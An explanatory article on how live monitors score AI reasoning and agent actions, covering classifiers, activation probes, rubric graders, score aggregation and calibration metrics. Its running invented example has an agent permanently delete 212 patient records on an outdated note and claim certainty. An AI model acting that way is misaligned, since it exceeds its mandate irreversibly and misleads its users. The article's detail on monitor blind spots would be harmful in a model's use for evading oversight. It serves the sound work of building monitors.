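# Risk scores and calibration metrics for monitoring AI reasoning in operation

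## What is scored, and how a score reaches a dashboard

In automated monitoring of AI reasoning, an organisation that runs an AI system uses other software to grade what the system writes and does, response by response, and shows the grades on a live dashboard. The system is built around a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account, over several steps without a person directing each one.

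Many current models write out intermediate working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Operators grade the trace along with the answer because it can reveal problems that the answer alone does not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the trace for misbehaviour as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

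*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal arrangement as a group of human experts who review every output. This is impractical for a large service, so operators instead use a rater, which is any automated system that scores a response or trace. A rater may be a classifier trained on labelled examples, a probe that reads the model's internal activity, or another language model with written scoring instructions. A monitor consists of a rater, a threshold, and a rule for what happens when a score crosses that threshold.

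### The path of one response

An invented AI agent works as an office assistant for small firms and gives 1,000,000 responses a day. A response is everything the agent produces after a request: its trace, tool calls and answer. The manager of a dental practice asks the agent how long the practice must keep former patients' records, and tells it to delete anything older. The agent searches the practice's shared folder and opens a 2016 note that gives the period as seven years. It then finds 212 records past that age in the patient database, deletes them permanently and replies: "You must keep records for seven years. I am certain of this. I have deleted the 212 older records." In this example, the legal period rose to ten years in 2021, so the practice still needed many of those records.

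The service first logs what happened. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, is developing formats for AI systems. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for logging an agent's run, including the agent's name and version, the conversation, and the model the application requested. OpenTelemetry's Python code labels reasoning as a different type of content from ordinary text, so an operator can send the reasoning to one rater and the answer to another.

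Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, a log includes messages, which are likely to contain personal data, only if the operator opts in. A log can therefore record that the dental practice made a request, which model handled it and how many tokens (pieces of text) it used, without including anything the agent wrote.

Cost also limits what operators keep. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that for a bank whose AI agents check new clients, storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical. They recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher. A system's coverage is the share of its activity that the operator logs and scores, and the figures on a dashboard are based only on that share.

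Raters then score the record. OpenTelemetry's format for a result includes the score and the name of the metric. It can also include a label such as "pass" or "fail", an explanation and the identifier of the response. The label is there because a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

Next, the threshold turns some scores into flags. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a small worked example for agent actions. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, a language model gives the unclear ones a risk score from 0 to 100, and the threshold determines how many go to a person. The test set held only 125 actions, which one author labelled, so the example illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how well such a monitor would perform elsewhere.

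A flag can halt the response or bring in a stronger rater or a human reviewer. For human review, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises operators to name the person or role that decides whether an agent's proposed work takes effect. It also recommends comparing reviewers' verdicts with the monitor's decisions, separately for each risk level and monitor version. A reviewer's verdict can then serve as a reference label, the judgement that testers treat as correct when they check a rater.

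Software counts flags and averages scores over an hour or a day, then charts the results, including scores that raised no flag. Grafana's *GenAI evaluations*, the documentation for one such dashboard, lists scores from 0.0 to 1.0, adjustable thresholds, yes-or-no verdicts with explanations, and trends over time. The dashboard covers hallucination (false or nonsensical statements), bias and toxicity. Grafana calls the scores "confidence levels", a term that is easy to confuse with the confidence expressed in the monitored response.

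### Four ratings, one response

Operators can ask their raters at least four questions about a response. The table applies them to the dental practice's response, with invented scores from 0 to 1.

| Rating | Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | How likely or how serious is a harmful failure? | 0.90 (high is bad) | The agent permanently deleted medical records |
| Confidence rating | Does the certainty of the response fit its grounds? | 0.20 (high is good) | "I am certain" rests on a single note from 2016 |
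| Evidence rating | Do the given sources and records support the claims? | 0.95 (high is good) | The note gives seven years, and the database log shows 212 deletions |
| Coherence rating | Do the steps of the trace fit together and lead to the conclusion? | 0.95 (high is good) | Retention period, cut-off date, list and deletion follow in order |

All four scores can be right at once. The evidence rater compared the claims with the material in the folder, and the note does give seven years. The law itself was not in the folder, so the rater did not check whether the note is still correct. The coherence rater checked whether each step followed from the one before, which it can do even when the premise is outdated. A high coherence rating also does not establish that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

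Small changes to the response could change one score with little effect on the others. If the agent had listed the 212 records and asked before deleting them, the risk score would be much lower and the evidence rating would barely change. If it had written that the note was ten years old and might be out of date, the confidence rating would rise, although the deletion would be just as harmful. An arithmetic error in the trace would lower only coherence if the agent never used the result in its answer.

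An operator who wants a single number has to combine these scores, which loses information. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GovLLM, a prototype in which language models rate live responses from 0 to 1 on criteria such as transparency and data protection. GovLLM multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, and the risk score reversed so that high is always good, the same method would give the dental response a middling (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.55, even though it destroyed records the practice had to keep. To guard against this kind of averaging, GovLLM sends no further traffic to a model that falls below the minimum on any one criterion, however high its total.

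Dussert also proposes sending a case to a person when raters marking the same criterion disagree by more than a set amount, but the paper leaves testing this to future work. Such disagreement probably means that at least one rater is wrong or the criterion is unclear. The four scores in the table, however, differ because they are based on different questions, so more accurate raters would not make them agree.

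### Scoring during, just after and long after a response

The timing of scoring determines what it can still prevent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and halts the agent or passes the case to a human. This monitoring is needed more when an action has higher stakes or is harder to undo. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages among the irreversible actions.

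Scoring during the response is the only kind that could have saved the dental records, but it is also the hardest, because the rater sees only part of the response. Schirmer and colleagues tested a simple version in which a rater scores the output for safety at every step and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. They measured detection delay, the average fraction of steps the model had completed when a correct alarm came. On mathematics problems, monitors with a single fixed threshold caught wrong solutions about halfway through. An alarm at that point is useful when the harm lies in a finished text that someone will read, but it may be too late for an agent, which could run the delete command in the first half. Partnership on AI therefore recommends checks before an action as well as during execution and across steps.

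Looking across steps matters because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an outcome that nobody would approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a long-running autonomous internal model. The monitor reviews the session's full history and can pause the work and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

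Live scoring adds computation to every response. Operators can reduce the added computation by running a light check on everything and a heavier one on the small share that looks risky. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the AI developer Anthropic used this arrangement to cut the extra computation for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%.

A rater that scores just after the response has the complete trace and answer. If the service waits for the score before it shows the answer, it can hold back harmful text. For a chatbot that only writes text, this prevents nearly as much harm as live scoring does. At the dental practice, it would stop the manager from reading a wrong statement about the law, but the records would already be gone. A quick alert might still help someone restore them from a backup. This difference matters more as agents do more than write. Srikumar and Nguyen put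 the share of agents' tools that act directly, for instance by editing files or making payments, at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

Scoring stored logs hours or weeks later can't prevent the failure being scored, but it can shorten one that is still going on and prevent the next. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before it was caught. A monitor that reads logs once a day would have been slower. However, later scoring allows slower, more careful raters, and it can use facts that came to light afterwards, such as a complaint from the dental practice. An operator can also run a new rater over old traffic if the log kept the text.

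### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose 100 of the office assistant's 1,000,000 daily responses are unsafe, including the dental one. The base rate, the share of all responses that actually have the fault, is then 0.01%. A real operator does not know this number and has to estimate it.

Rates this low occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure measures signs of distress in conversations, not unsafe replies from the model, but the measurement problem is the same. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, small differences in method can change the reported numbers significantly.

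Now let a monitor score every response. Two rates describe how it behaves:

- **Recall** is the share of truly unsafe responses that the monitor flags. Schirmer and colleagues call it power. Here it is 90%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of safe responses that the monitor flags. Here it is 1%.

Together with the base rate, they fix the count in each of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
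|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Unsafe** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Safe** | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe is the monitor's **precision**. Here it is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%, which means one unsafe response in every 112 flags. Recall is much higher, at 90%, because it divides the same 90 responses by the 100 unsafe responses instead of by all the flags. Most of the flags fall on safe responses, which are far more numerous. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

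For a base rate *b*, a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because this formula includes the base rate, you can't simply apply a precision figure from a test to live traffic. The same monitor, with the same 90% recall and 1% false-alarm rate, has a precision of 98.9% on a test set in which half the responses are unsafe.

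Plain accuracy, the share of all responses that the monitor sorts correctly, is even less informative. The monitor in the table sorts 989,991 responses correctly, or 99.0%. A monitor that never flags anything would sort 999,900 correctly, or 99.99%, while missing every unsafe response. The share of responses that the monitor flags is easy to plot on a dashboard, but for this day it would be 1.01%, about a hundred times the true share of unsafe responses.

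## How a risk score for one response is built

The dental response in the example has a risk score of 0.90. That number could be a classifier's probability for the word "unsafe", the output of a probe on the agent's internal activity, or a grade on a written severity scale. It means something different in each case, so an operator who switches raters can't expect the old threshold to flag the same responses.

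### A classifier's probability for "unsafe"

A safety classifier is usually a language model trained to judge whether a text breaks a given rule. It reads the user's request, the response and the wording of the rule. The classifiers in *ShieldGemma* (2024), from Google, start their answer with "Yes" or "No", while others answer "safe" or "unsafe".

The risk score comes from the moment just before the classifier writes that word. A language model first computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. The score uses only two of these numbers. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, give the formula as follows, where *u* is the logit of "unsafe" and *s* is the logit of "safe":

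risk score = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

If the classifier arrives at *u* = 2.2 and *s* = 0 for the dental response, the score is 9.03 / 10.03, or 0.90.

Small choices in this step change the score. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 45% to "Yes", 20% to "yes" and 30% to "No". Comparing only "Yes" with "No" gives 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all variants of each word among the most likely tokens, which gives 0.65 / 0.95 = 0.68. The formula in *ShieldGemma* also includes a temperature setting, and values above 1 move every score towards 0.5. At a temperature of 2, the dental response would score 0.75 instead of 0.90. Responses would stay in the same order, but this one would now fall below a threshold of 0.8.

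The classifier reads the whole text but outputs only one word, so it uses less compute than a rater that explains its grade. The operator still has to run a second language model on every response.

The score's main weakness is that it measures the classifier's confidence that a text breaks the rule, not how much harm the text would do. A classifier may give a mild insult a 99% chance of being harassment, and a deletion only a 60% chance of having destroyed something important. Ding and colleagues tested whether moving the threshold could compensate for this. Human annotators, starting from a language model's draft labels, sorted 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses into five levels of severity. The researchers then tested classifiers under a strict policy, which allows only benign text, and under two looser ones. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, here out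 of 100.

On prompts, the score of the classifier Qwen3Guard fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loosest, even though the researchers picked a new threshold for each policy. Part of this drop comes from the test set, where half the texts are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter are under the loosest, which reduces precision. The smaller share of unsafe texts doesn't explain the whole drop, because a rater that Ding and colleagues trained to score severity fell only from 84.0 to 78.3 on the same prompts.

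A classifier also finds only what its rules cover. ShieldGemma has rules for six types of harm, including hate speech, harassment and dangerous content. It scores a response on each type, and the highest score becomes the overall score. None of the six covers deleting a customer's files, so the dental response would probably score close to zero unless the operator wrote a rule for it. Detection rates differ widely between classifiers even on harms that developers commonly test for. *BELLS-O* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard in its strict setting detected 85% to 100% of harmful exchanges, depending on the type of harm, while the smallest ShieldGemma model detected between 0% and 58% in ten of the types.

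*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) attributes further failures to how developers train these classifiers. A model that only has to produce one correct word can rely on telltale phrases and ignore the rest of the text. In one illustration, the words "credit card details" dominated the verdicts of existing classifiers. The paper's own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the response and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. LLaDA-Guard had the best average rank across seven benchmarks, but it has to reconstruct the text repeatedly under both assumptions.

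Lek and colleagues turn this difference into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A difference of 2.2 then gives a probability of 90%, as before. If only 0.01% of responses are unsafe, as in the office assistant's service, the same difference gives a probability of about 0.09%.

### A probe on the model's activations

A probe computes the score from the activations of the agent's own model, without the second language model. Activations are long lists of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next as it processes each token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives one logit per token, which a standard formula converts to a score between 0 and 1. To find the weights, engineers run texts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, save the activations, and adjust the weights until the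 scores match the labels as closely as possible.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read a single layer from the middle of the model. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reads the joined activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and using fewer layers gave worse results. Its training labels came from another classifier, so it could also have learned that classifier's mistakes.

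Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. An operator who changes models has to train a new probe, and one who rents a model over the internet usually can't see the activations at all. The random starting point of training also affects a probe's scores. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times and found that individual versions could differ substantially, so a probe retrained on the same data may score the same traffic differently.

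Probes can also fail on text unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The simplest probe missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones. Training on long prompts fixed most of this problem for another type of probe, but took 22 times as much compute.

### A grade against a written rubric

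A rubric grader is a language model that receives the response with a description of each severity level and returns a level or a number. For example, the descriptions in *BingoGuard* (2025) rank a response that is harmful in every possible context above one that could be read as harmless. They rank an opinion lower if it contains no explicit hate speech or attacks on an identity group, even if the grader finds it offensive.

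Rubrics for traces need their own wording, because a model may discuss a harmful request to refuse it. *ReasoningShield* (2025) defines three safety levels for traces and assigns level 0, the safe level, to traces in which the model rejects a harmful query. For an agent, a rubric also needs a weight for irreversible actions, since criteria about tone and graphic detail would not help with the deleted dental records.

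Ding and colleagues divided a scale from 0 to 100 into five levels of 20 points each: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. An operator can set the threshold at 20 for a strict policy or 60 for a loose one. To create training data, the researchers had a large language model grade existing examples against the rubric. They then rescaled each grade to match the example's existing label, using the range 0 to 40 for "safe" and 40 to 100 for "unsafe". A grade of 70 therefore became 28 if the label was "safe" and 82 if it was "unsafe". They trained a smaller model, FlexGuard, to reproduce the type of harm and the score.

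Rubric grades accounted for most of this procedure's gain over training on only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. With those labels alone, the same small model reached an average F1 of 64.6 on responses across the three policies. Training it on random scores, high for unsafe examples and low for safe ones, gave 58.5, so a finer scale did not help on its own. Training on rubric grades gave 75.3, and the full procedure gave 80.3. GPT-5, with a rubric in its prompt but no special training, averaged 77.4.

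Rubric graders use the most compute of these raters because they usually write out their reasons before they give a score. They also need enough context to choose a level. A grader without access to the law could reasonably place the dental response at either of two very different levels. If the seven-year period is still correct, the deletion is routine housekeeping, which is level 1. If the period has changed, the practice has permanently lost records that it must keep, which is level 5.

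Operators often turn this kind of hesitation into one number. The software reads the probability that the grader gives to each level, or asks for a grade many times and counts the answers. It then calculates an expected score, where *p*₁ is the probability of level 1, and so on:

expected score = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of formula to grade machine-written text, partly because whole-number grades left too many texts tied. The formula works well when the grader splits its probability between neighbouring levels. But suppose the grader puts 70% on level 1 and 30% on level 5 for the dental response. The expected score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, which looks like a minor problem even though the grader gave no probability to level 2 or level 3.

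A response with 80% on level 2 and 20% on level 3 also scores 2.2. An operator can tell the two apart by also checking the probability of level 4 or above, which is 30% for the dental response and zero for the other. Showing only the most likely level would not help, because the dental response would appear as level 1. The formula also treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 4 to level 5, though few rubrics are designed that way.

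### ProbGuard and the risk of an unfinished response

A response is harder to grade before it is finished. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, August 2026) estimates how likely a response is to turn out unsafe when the model has written only the first few tokens.

This risk has no ready-made label, because the same opening can lead to a safe or an unsafe response. Huang and colleagues therefore stopped a model after a few tokens, let it continue from that point 16 separate times, and had a judge model mark each continuation as safe or unsafe. The share marked unsafe is the training target, so 4 unsafe continuations out of 16 give a target of 0.25. They then trained ProbGuard to predict this target from the user's request and the opening, so it does not need to generate any continuations in operation.

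At each step of the opening, ProbGuard receives the 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities, and averages the vectors that represent those tokens, weighted by probability. This gives it information that isn't in the text. If the office assistant writes "seven" in its answer about the retention period, only the probabilities show whether the model gave "seven" a probability of 99% or 55%, with most of the rest on "ten". ProbGuard doesn't need access to activations, so it can work with different models, but the operator must be able to see the token probabilities.

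Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods: six safety classifiers, three probes, two monitors designed for unfinished text, and two methods that ask a language model how confident it is. They ran the comparison on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and three sets of prompts, and measured error in two ways for each combination. ProbGuard came closest to the targets in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

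Another test of ProbGuard used 200 harmful requests, each adapted in six ways to get past a model's own refusals. Without protection, the model Qwen3-8B gave an unsafe response to 54% of the adapted requests from one collection and 38% from another. When ProbGuard could stop the response after ten tokens, these rates fell to 0.83% and 0.67%. The average across both collections was 0.75% for ProbGuard and 2.42% for the best competing method. These figures count only the unsafe responses that got through, so a monitor that stopped every response, including harmless ones, would score 0%.

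With 16 continuations, the target can only take values in steps of about 0.06. An opening with a 1% risk would get a target of exactly 0 about 85% of the time, so a single target is a poor measure of rare failures. In a test, the judge model also marked 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe, which amounts to nearly one in every 16 safe continuations. Huang and colleagues used targets from this judge both to train ProbGuard and to measure it, so their comparison of errors would not reveal such mistakes. The comparison also favours ProbGuard over classifiers that were not trained to predict this target.

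Another experiment suggests that most of the improvement comes from the sampled targets. A version of ProbGuard that used only the chosen tokens, without the probabilities of the alternatives, did almost as well on two of the three models, and slightly better on one of the two measures. It did clearly worse on the third model.

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to score an unfinished response on what the model has written so far, whereas ProbGuard's score reflects how the response will probably turn out. A score of 0.5 halfway through a response therefore means something different in each system. The probe needed a change in training because its labels apply to whole exchanges. If half of the exchanges with the same harmless opening later become harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5. The changed training lets the probe keep scoring the opening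 as harmless and react only when harmful text appears.

### From step scores to one score

An agent's response can have many steps. If a rater scores each step, the operator needs a rule to combine the scores into one. Suppose a rater gives the six steps of the dental response these risk scores: 0.05 for searching the folder, 0.05 for opening the note, 0.10 for working out the cut-off date, 0.15 for finding the 212 records, 0.95 for deleting them and 0.20 for the reply.

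| Rule | Combined risk | When it misleads |
|---|---:|---|
| Minimum | 0.05 | One harmless step hides all the others |
| Maximum | 0.95 | One mistaken step score flags a sound response |
| Mean | 0.25 | Many harmless steps outweigh a harmful one |
| Last step | 0.20 | The harm happens earlier and the response ends harmlessly |

Taking the minimum step score makes sense when a high score is good, for instance when a rater scores whether each step of a proof is correct, because one wrong step can invalidate the proof. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied the scores of the steps in mathematical solutions to estimate the probability that every step was right. Multiplying penalises long solutions, so 20 steps that each score 0.98 give a total of 0.67.

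The last step's score can summarize a response well in mathematics, where that step contains the answer and the rater has already read everything before it. But an agent's last step is often just a polite message about what it has done. Using the last step's score works better when the model considers a harmful plan and then rejects it, whereas using the highest step score would flag that trace because of the rejected plan.

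The maximum becomes less reliable as responses get longer. If a rater wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless responses with 20 steps. The maximum can also miss harm that builds up over several steps if no single step scores highly.

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems when they combined the scores of single tokens. The probe that missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts took the mean, so a short harmful passage hardly changed the result. One of their probes that used maximum scores missed none of these attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. A compromise, which averaged the scores within windows of ten tokens and took the highest average, missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues similarly averaged over 16 tokens during training so that one token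 with an unusually high score would not flag a whole exchange.

Windows work well for text, because a harmful passage usually extends over many tokens, but less well for actions. The deletion in the dental response was real but took only one step, so with a window of two steps the highest average is (0.95 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.575. An operator could instead average the token scores within each step and then take the maximum over the steps that change something, such as deletions and payments.

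### Composite scores

An operator may multiply a response's severity level by its likelihood level to get a risk score. Safety engineers have long done this with risk matrices, tables with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. On scales from 1 to 5, a grave but unlikely harm (5 × 1) gets the same score as a trivial but almost certain one (1 × 5).

These levels are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distance between levels. Suppose severity 1 is a loss of €10 and severity 5 a loss of €100,000, while likelihood 1 means 1% and likelihood 5 means 90%. A response with severity 5 and likelihood 1 has an expected loss of €1,000, and one with severity 1 and likelihood 5 has an expected loss of €9, but both have a score of 5.

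The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. Cox also pointed out that two people can rate the same risk differently, because placing an uncertain harm in a category takes judgement.

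One of Cox's examples uses severity and likelihood scales from 0 to 1, each split at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one of them is above it. Severity and likelihood always add up to 0.75 in this example, so worse harms are rarer. A risk with severity 0.40 and likelihood 0.35 is "low", and their product is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.10 and likelihood 0.65 is "medium", although its product is only 0.065. Every "medium" risk has a smaller product than every "low" one, and Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". The pattern is plausible for an AI service, where common mistakes are often minor and serious ones are rare.

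Some researchers have responded by trying to improve the matrix. Levine (2012), in *Improving Risk Matrices*, recommends logarithmic scales, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below, such as ten times as much. Adding the severity and likelihood levels then ranks risks correctly by expected loss. For example, severity 5 and likelihood 1 have the same expected loss as severity 1 and likelihood 5, or severity 3 and likelihood 3. All three pairs add up to 6, whereas multiplying them gives 5, 5 and 9. Duijm (2015), in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices*, accepts many of the weaknesses, gives advice on designing better matrices, and discusses replacing them with diagrams that have continuous scales. Cox himself did not reject matrices altogether, but asked people to use them with caution and explain the judgements behind them.

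Risk matrices are easiest to justify in meetings where experts can give only rough estimates and need a shared picture of the risks. They are harder to justify for a dashboard, because software can store a probability and an estimated loss without rounding them to five levels. The operator still has to estimate the loss, though, and a more precise calculation does not correct a poor estimate.

Averaging causes a different problem, though it works reasonably well when the scores measure the same thing. Cunningham and colleagues average the logits of a probe and a classifier that both estimate whether an exchange is harmful, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The probe and classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, and a combination of this kind stopped more attacks than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to evaluate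 it, which may slightly overstate the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

A dashboard average usually combines ratings of different qualities. Suppose a response is rated 0.90 for confidence, 0.95 for evidence, 0.90 for coherence and 0.10 for safety, where high is always good. The mean is 0.71, so the response passes a limit of 0.70. It would still pass with a safety rating of 0.05. Giving safety more weight helps, but if the other three ratings were perfect, safety would need more than a third of the total weight for a rating of 0.10 to fail the response. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four ratings and takes the fourth root, gives 0.53, so the response fails. However, the same response would pass with a safety rating of 0.32.

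A veto, such as GovLLM's minimum for each criterion, removes this trade-off. With a minimum of 0.50 for safety, the response fails whatever its other ratings are. However, each added veto can cause more false alarms. If four raters each wrongly reject 1% of safe responses, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject 3.9%. In the office assistant's service, that is about 39,400 safe responses a day, compared with 9,999 with one rater. An operator can limit false alarms by applying vetoes only to criteria where a low rating is unacceptable by itself. A low coherence rating, for example, may not justify blocking a harmless answer.

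Showing the ratings separately keeps all the information. A reviewer who sees 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 side by side will notice the last number and know what to check. Nobody can read four numbers for each of 1,000,000 responses, so separate ratings work for the cases that reach a person and for charts of each rating over time, but automatic decisions still need a rule.

Such a rule can also keep the scores separate. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts in Bangla, calculates the probability that a prompt is unsafe and an uncertainty score, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely category. It refuses a prompt if its probability of being unsafe is at least 0.43, and sends it for review if its uncertainty score is at least 0.45. Suppose a prompt has a 0.25 probability of being unsafe, and its most likely category has a probability of 0.40. Its uncertainty score is 0.60,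 so it goes to review. A filter that compared the average of the two scores, 0.425, with either limit would have let the prompt through.

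## Calibration of risk scores and of stated confidence

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a tester cannot measure it from a single response. The dental agent wrote "I am certain" and was wrong. If "certain" means a probability of 99%, a perfectly calibrated agent still gets one in a hundred such answers wrong, and this could be that one. To check the agent's calibration, a tester has to collect many answers that it gave with the same certainty and count how many were right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

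The confidence rating of 0.20 for the dental response is therefore a judgement about whether its stated confidence fits the evidence, even if a dashboard labels it "calibration". Such a rating is useful because the rater doesn't need to know the right answer. But the response would have received the same rating if the law had never changed and its answer had been correct. Averaging many such ratings doesn't measure calibration either, because the raters didn't compare the answers with the truth.

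### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a tester has reference labels for 1,000 responses, and a rater gave each response one of three risk scores:

| Risk score | Responses | Faulty | Share faulty | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 800 | 16 | 2% | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.30 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of faulty responses against the score. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. Here all three points lie below it, because the rater overstates the risk at every level. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so testers often add a bar chart of the scores underneath.

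The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of responses in each group:

ECE = 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.069

Some papers multiply ECE by 100 and would report 0.069 as 6.9. An ECE of 0.069 doesn't show whether the rater overstates or understates the risk. It also gives little weight to high scores, which are usually the ones that raise flags. The gap of 0.30 for the highest scores adds only 0.015 to the total. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap.

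Most raters give scores such as 0.1372 and seldom repeat one. Testers therefore sort the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its responses that are faulty. The resulting expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose 100 responses score 0.12 and 2% are faulty, while another 100 score 0.18 and 28% are faulty. A single bin from 0.1 to 0.2 has an average score of 0.15 and a faulty share of 15%, so the ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, each group has a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10.

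Narrower bins create a different problem because each holds fewer responses. If a bin contains ten responses with a score of 0.5, a perfectly calibrated rater will show an average gap of about 0.12 by chance alone. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got very different diagrams.

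Equal-width bins are a particularly poor choice for rare faults. With ten bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.1, so for the office assistant it would combine responses at the base rate of 0.0001 with others a thousand times as risky.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss avoid bins by comparing each risk score *p* with the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a faulty response and 0 for a sound one. Both are averages over all responses, and lower values are better:

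Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

log loss = average of −*y* × ln(*p*) − (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *p*)

The Brier score and log loss differ mainly in how much they penalize confident mistakes. A faulty response with a risk score of 0.01 adds 0.98 to the sum for the Brier score and 4.61 to the sum for log loss. At a risk score of 0.0001, the Brier term barely rises, to 1.00, while the log loss term doubles to 9.21. A score of exactly 0 for a faulty response makes the log loss infinite.

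Both measures are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a rater can expect the best result only by reporting the true probability. They also reward discrimination along with calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues separate the two by splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is how much the Brier score would improve if the tester replaced each risk score with the share of responses at that score that are really faulty. Discrimination is how much these corrected scores improve on giving every response the base rate. Uncertainty is the Brier score of that constant forecast, so it depends only on the base rate. For the 1,000 responses above, where the base rate is 7.6%, the split is:

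0.0629 = 0.0112 − 0.0185 + 0.0702

Correcting the scores would therefore reduce the Brier score to 0.0517. Reducing it further requires a rater that better separates faulty responses from sound ones.

Log loss can be split in the same way, but the parts are on a different scale. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the uncertainty part for a set of solar flare forecasts is 0.211 under the Brier score and 0.614 under log loss. The uncertainty part also changes with the base rate, so the Brier score may be lower on another test set only because faults were rarer there.

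### A perfect calibration error with no information

Suppose a rater gives each of the office assistant's 1,000,000 daily responses a risk score of 0.0001. Since 100 of them are unsafe, the score equals the base rate and the ECE is zero. But the scores don't help the operator decide which responses to check first, because they are all the same.

The monitor from the earlier example, which caught 90 of the 100 unsafe responses with 10,089 flags, is far more useful than the worthless constant rater. Yet it has a worse ECE and Brier score if its rater gives each flagged response a score of 0.5 and every other response a score of 0. Its ECE is then about 0.005, and its Brier score is about 0.0025, which is 25 times the constant rater's 0.0001.

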